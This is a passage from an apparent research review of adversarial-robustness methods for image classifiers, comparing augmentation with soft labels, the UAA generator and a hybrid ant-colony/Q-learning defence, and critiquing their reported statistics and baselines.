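Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) combined augmentations without adversarial training in *The Power of Many*. Their Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA) is a generator that adds a small perturbation to each training image. It is fully trained before the classifier's training begins, whereas earlier groups trained their generators alongside the classifier.

The program trains the generator against a classifier with fixed random weights, and creates a new classifier at the start of each epoch so that the generator cannot specialise in the weaknesses of one network. The generator learns perturbations of up to 0.03 per colour value (about 7.7/255) that raise the classifier's loss. After ten epochs, Wang, Li and colleagues freeze the generator and use it like any other augmentation, which requires one extra pass per image.

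The experiments also use label smoothing, or soft labels. The target probability for the correct class is 1 − λ, and the other classes share λ equally. With ten classes and λ = 0.1, for example, the targets are 0.9 for the correct class and about 0.011 for each of the others.

The table gives the accuracy of a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 under FGSM attack. RandomErasing blanks out part of an image, RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations, and AugMix blends several altered copies of one image. The score for UAA without other augmentations appears to come from training that also used soft labels.

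| Other augmentation | Ordinary labels | Soft labels | Soft labels and UAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60% | 16.67% | 39.93% |
| RandomErasing | 5.59% | 41.56% | 44.76% |
| RandAugment | 6.37% | 43.48% | 46.93% |
| AugMix | 3.75% | 44.15% | – |
| RandomErasing and AugMix | – | 46.93% | 54.62% |
| RandAugment and AugMix | – | 47.16% | 49.55% |

Single augmentations barely improve robustness when used with ordinary labels. Soft labels alone add 12 points and RandAugment alone adds less than 2, but together they add 39, about 25 more than the sum of their separate gains. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that much of the robustness credited to single augmentations comes from soft labels, including the blended labels used by methods such as mixup.

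The paper also describes UAA as working in synergy with other augmentations. UAA improves every combination in the table, by up to 7.69 points, but its gains overlap strongly with those of RandomErasing and RandAugment. Each of the three gains more than 20 points over soft labels alone, and pairing UAA with either of the others adds only 3 to 7 more, an interaction of about −20 points for both pairs. The best mixture still beats any single augmentation.

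These scores may not reflect real robustness. Soft labels discourage a network from becoming very confident, which can make its gradients less useful to an attacker, and FGSM relies on a single gradient step. A stronger attack would show whether this happened, but the study's PGD results are unreliable. A network trained against PGD scores 48.95% under FGSM and 68.00% under ten-step PGD, although a properly set PGD attack with the same budget should lower accuracy at least as far as FGSM does. The study includes no AutoAttack results.

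The network that combines UAA, RandomErasing and AugMix also has two different PGD scores, 48.83% in one table and 51.17% in another, although its clean and FGSM scores are the same in both. Wang, Li and colleagues report that it took about seven hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with almost eleven for PGD training, but measuring how much robustness is lost with the faster method would require a reliable attack.

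The results also include DiffuseMix, which uses a diffusion model to create new training images. With ordinary training, it scored 4.63% under FGSM, about the same as no augmentation. The large gains from generated images in other studies came with adversarial training, and this result doesn't suggest that such images help without it.

### An ant-colony search with a controller

*A Hybrid Ant Colony Optimization and Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Omidi Nasab, Bastami and colleagues, 2026) combines a search algorithm with a controller and reports that the two work better together than either does alone. Both parts adjust five settings of one defence: the share of adversarial examples in training, the quality of JPEG compression, the number of bits per colour value, the amount of smoothing and the confidence below which the system rejects an image. Neither part chooses an architecture,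 and the method uses no generated images.

Ant-colony optimisation imitates the way ants reinforce successful trails. Each option i has a pheromone level τ_i, and the program picks it with probability

$$p_i=\frac{\tau_i^{\alpha}\,\eta_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j \tau_j^{\alpha}\,\eta_j^{\beta}}$$

where η_i is an initial estimate of how promising the option is, and α and β weight the two terms. After each round, every pheromone level falls by 10%, and the options in successful configurations receive more. The program runs 30 rounds of 20 configurations, 600 in all. To save time, it tests each one on a three-layer network that trains for five epochs on a fifth of the data.

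The controller then adjusts the settings for each incoming batch of images. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state. The reward is 0.7 times robust accuracy plus 0.3 times clean accuracy, and the state includes the current robust accuracy and the type of attack. A deployed system cannot compute robust accuracy because it does not know the correct labels. One of the five settings, the share of adversarial examples in training, has no effect on a network that has finished training.

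On CIFAR-10, the hybrid scores 58.90% under 40-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 52.70% for TRADES. These results are weak evidence of robustness because JPEG compression and rounding can hide gradients, as in the early defences that adaptive attacks broke. Omidi Nasab and colleagues mention this weakness, but they tested only with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and report no attack adapted to the compression or the controller. They also don't explain how rejected images count toward robust accuracy.

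Their ablation has all four cells. They tested the method on text and on graphs (networks of linked items) as well as on images.

| Data | Neither | Controller | Ant colony | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 52.40% | 56.80% | 58.30% | 63.70% | +1.0 |
| Text | 68.10% | 74.20% | 76.50% | 83.20% | +0.6 |
| Graphs | 56.30% | 61.40% | 63.10% | 72.40% | +4.2 |

All three interactions are positive. If the reported variation is the standard deviation over five runs, each interaction has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The text interaction could then be due to chance, the image interaction is borderline, and the graph interaction is well beyond noise.

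However, the baselines do not match the rest of the paper. Omidi Nasab and colleagues describe the "neither" row as standard adversarial training, but in their main results adversarial training scores 74.30% on the text dataset and 61.30% on the graph dataset, 6.2 and 5.0 points higher than in that row. If those scores were the baseline, the controller alone would add almost nothing, and the interactions would rise to +6.8 and +9.2. For images, the combined score of 63.70% does not match any of the hybrid's published CIFAR-10 or MNIST scores.

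The significance tests contain errors too. With five pairs of runs, an exact two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot give a p-value below 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, yet the reported values range from 0.0068 to 0.0213. The paper also reports an effect size of 1.58 for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the PGD results differ by 6.2 points with standard deviations near 0.5, which would give an effect size of almost 12.

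### Three techniques in eight runs

Few robustness tests have combined controllers with generated images. GA3N combines a GAN with a policy network that chooses among the GAN's images, but its tests measured ordinary accuracy. AROID's main tests used no generated images. It might add little when training includes them, because other augmentations stopped helping once the training set included EDM images. A controller that chooses attack settings could still help.

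The best design for 50,000 photographs may not be the best for a million generated images. Researchers testing all eight combinations of the three techniques would therefore have to either repeat the architecture search for each kind of training or use one design in every run that includes a searched architecture. Repeating the search gives each combination its best chance, but using one design makes the results easier to compare.

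The experiment is computationally feasible. Training a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs takes about 92 processor-hours, so three runs of each of the eight combinations would take roughly 2,200, plus 44 to generate the images. That is less than the 2,650 processor-hours needed to train a single WRN-70-16 with Wang, Pang and colleagues' recipe, although the search and the controller would add to it. With s at 0.4 points, three runs per combination would estimate the three-way interaction with a standard deviation of about 0.65 points, which is small enough to detect an interaction of two points but not one of half a point.
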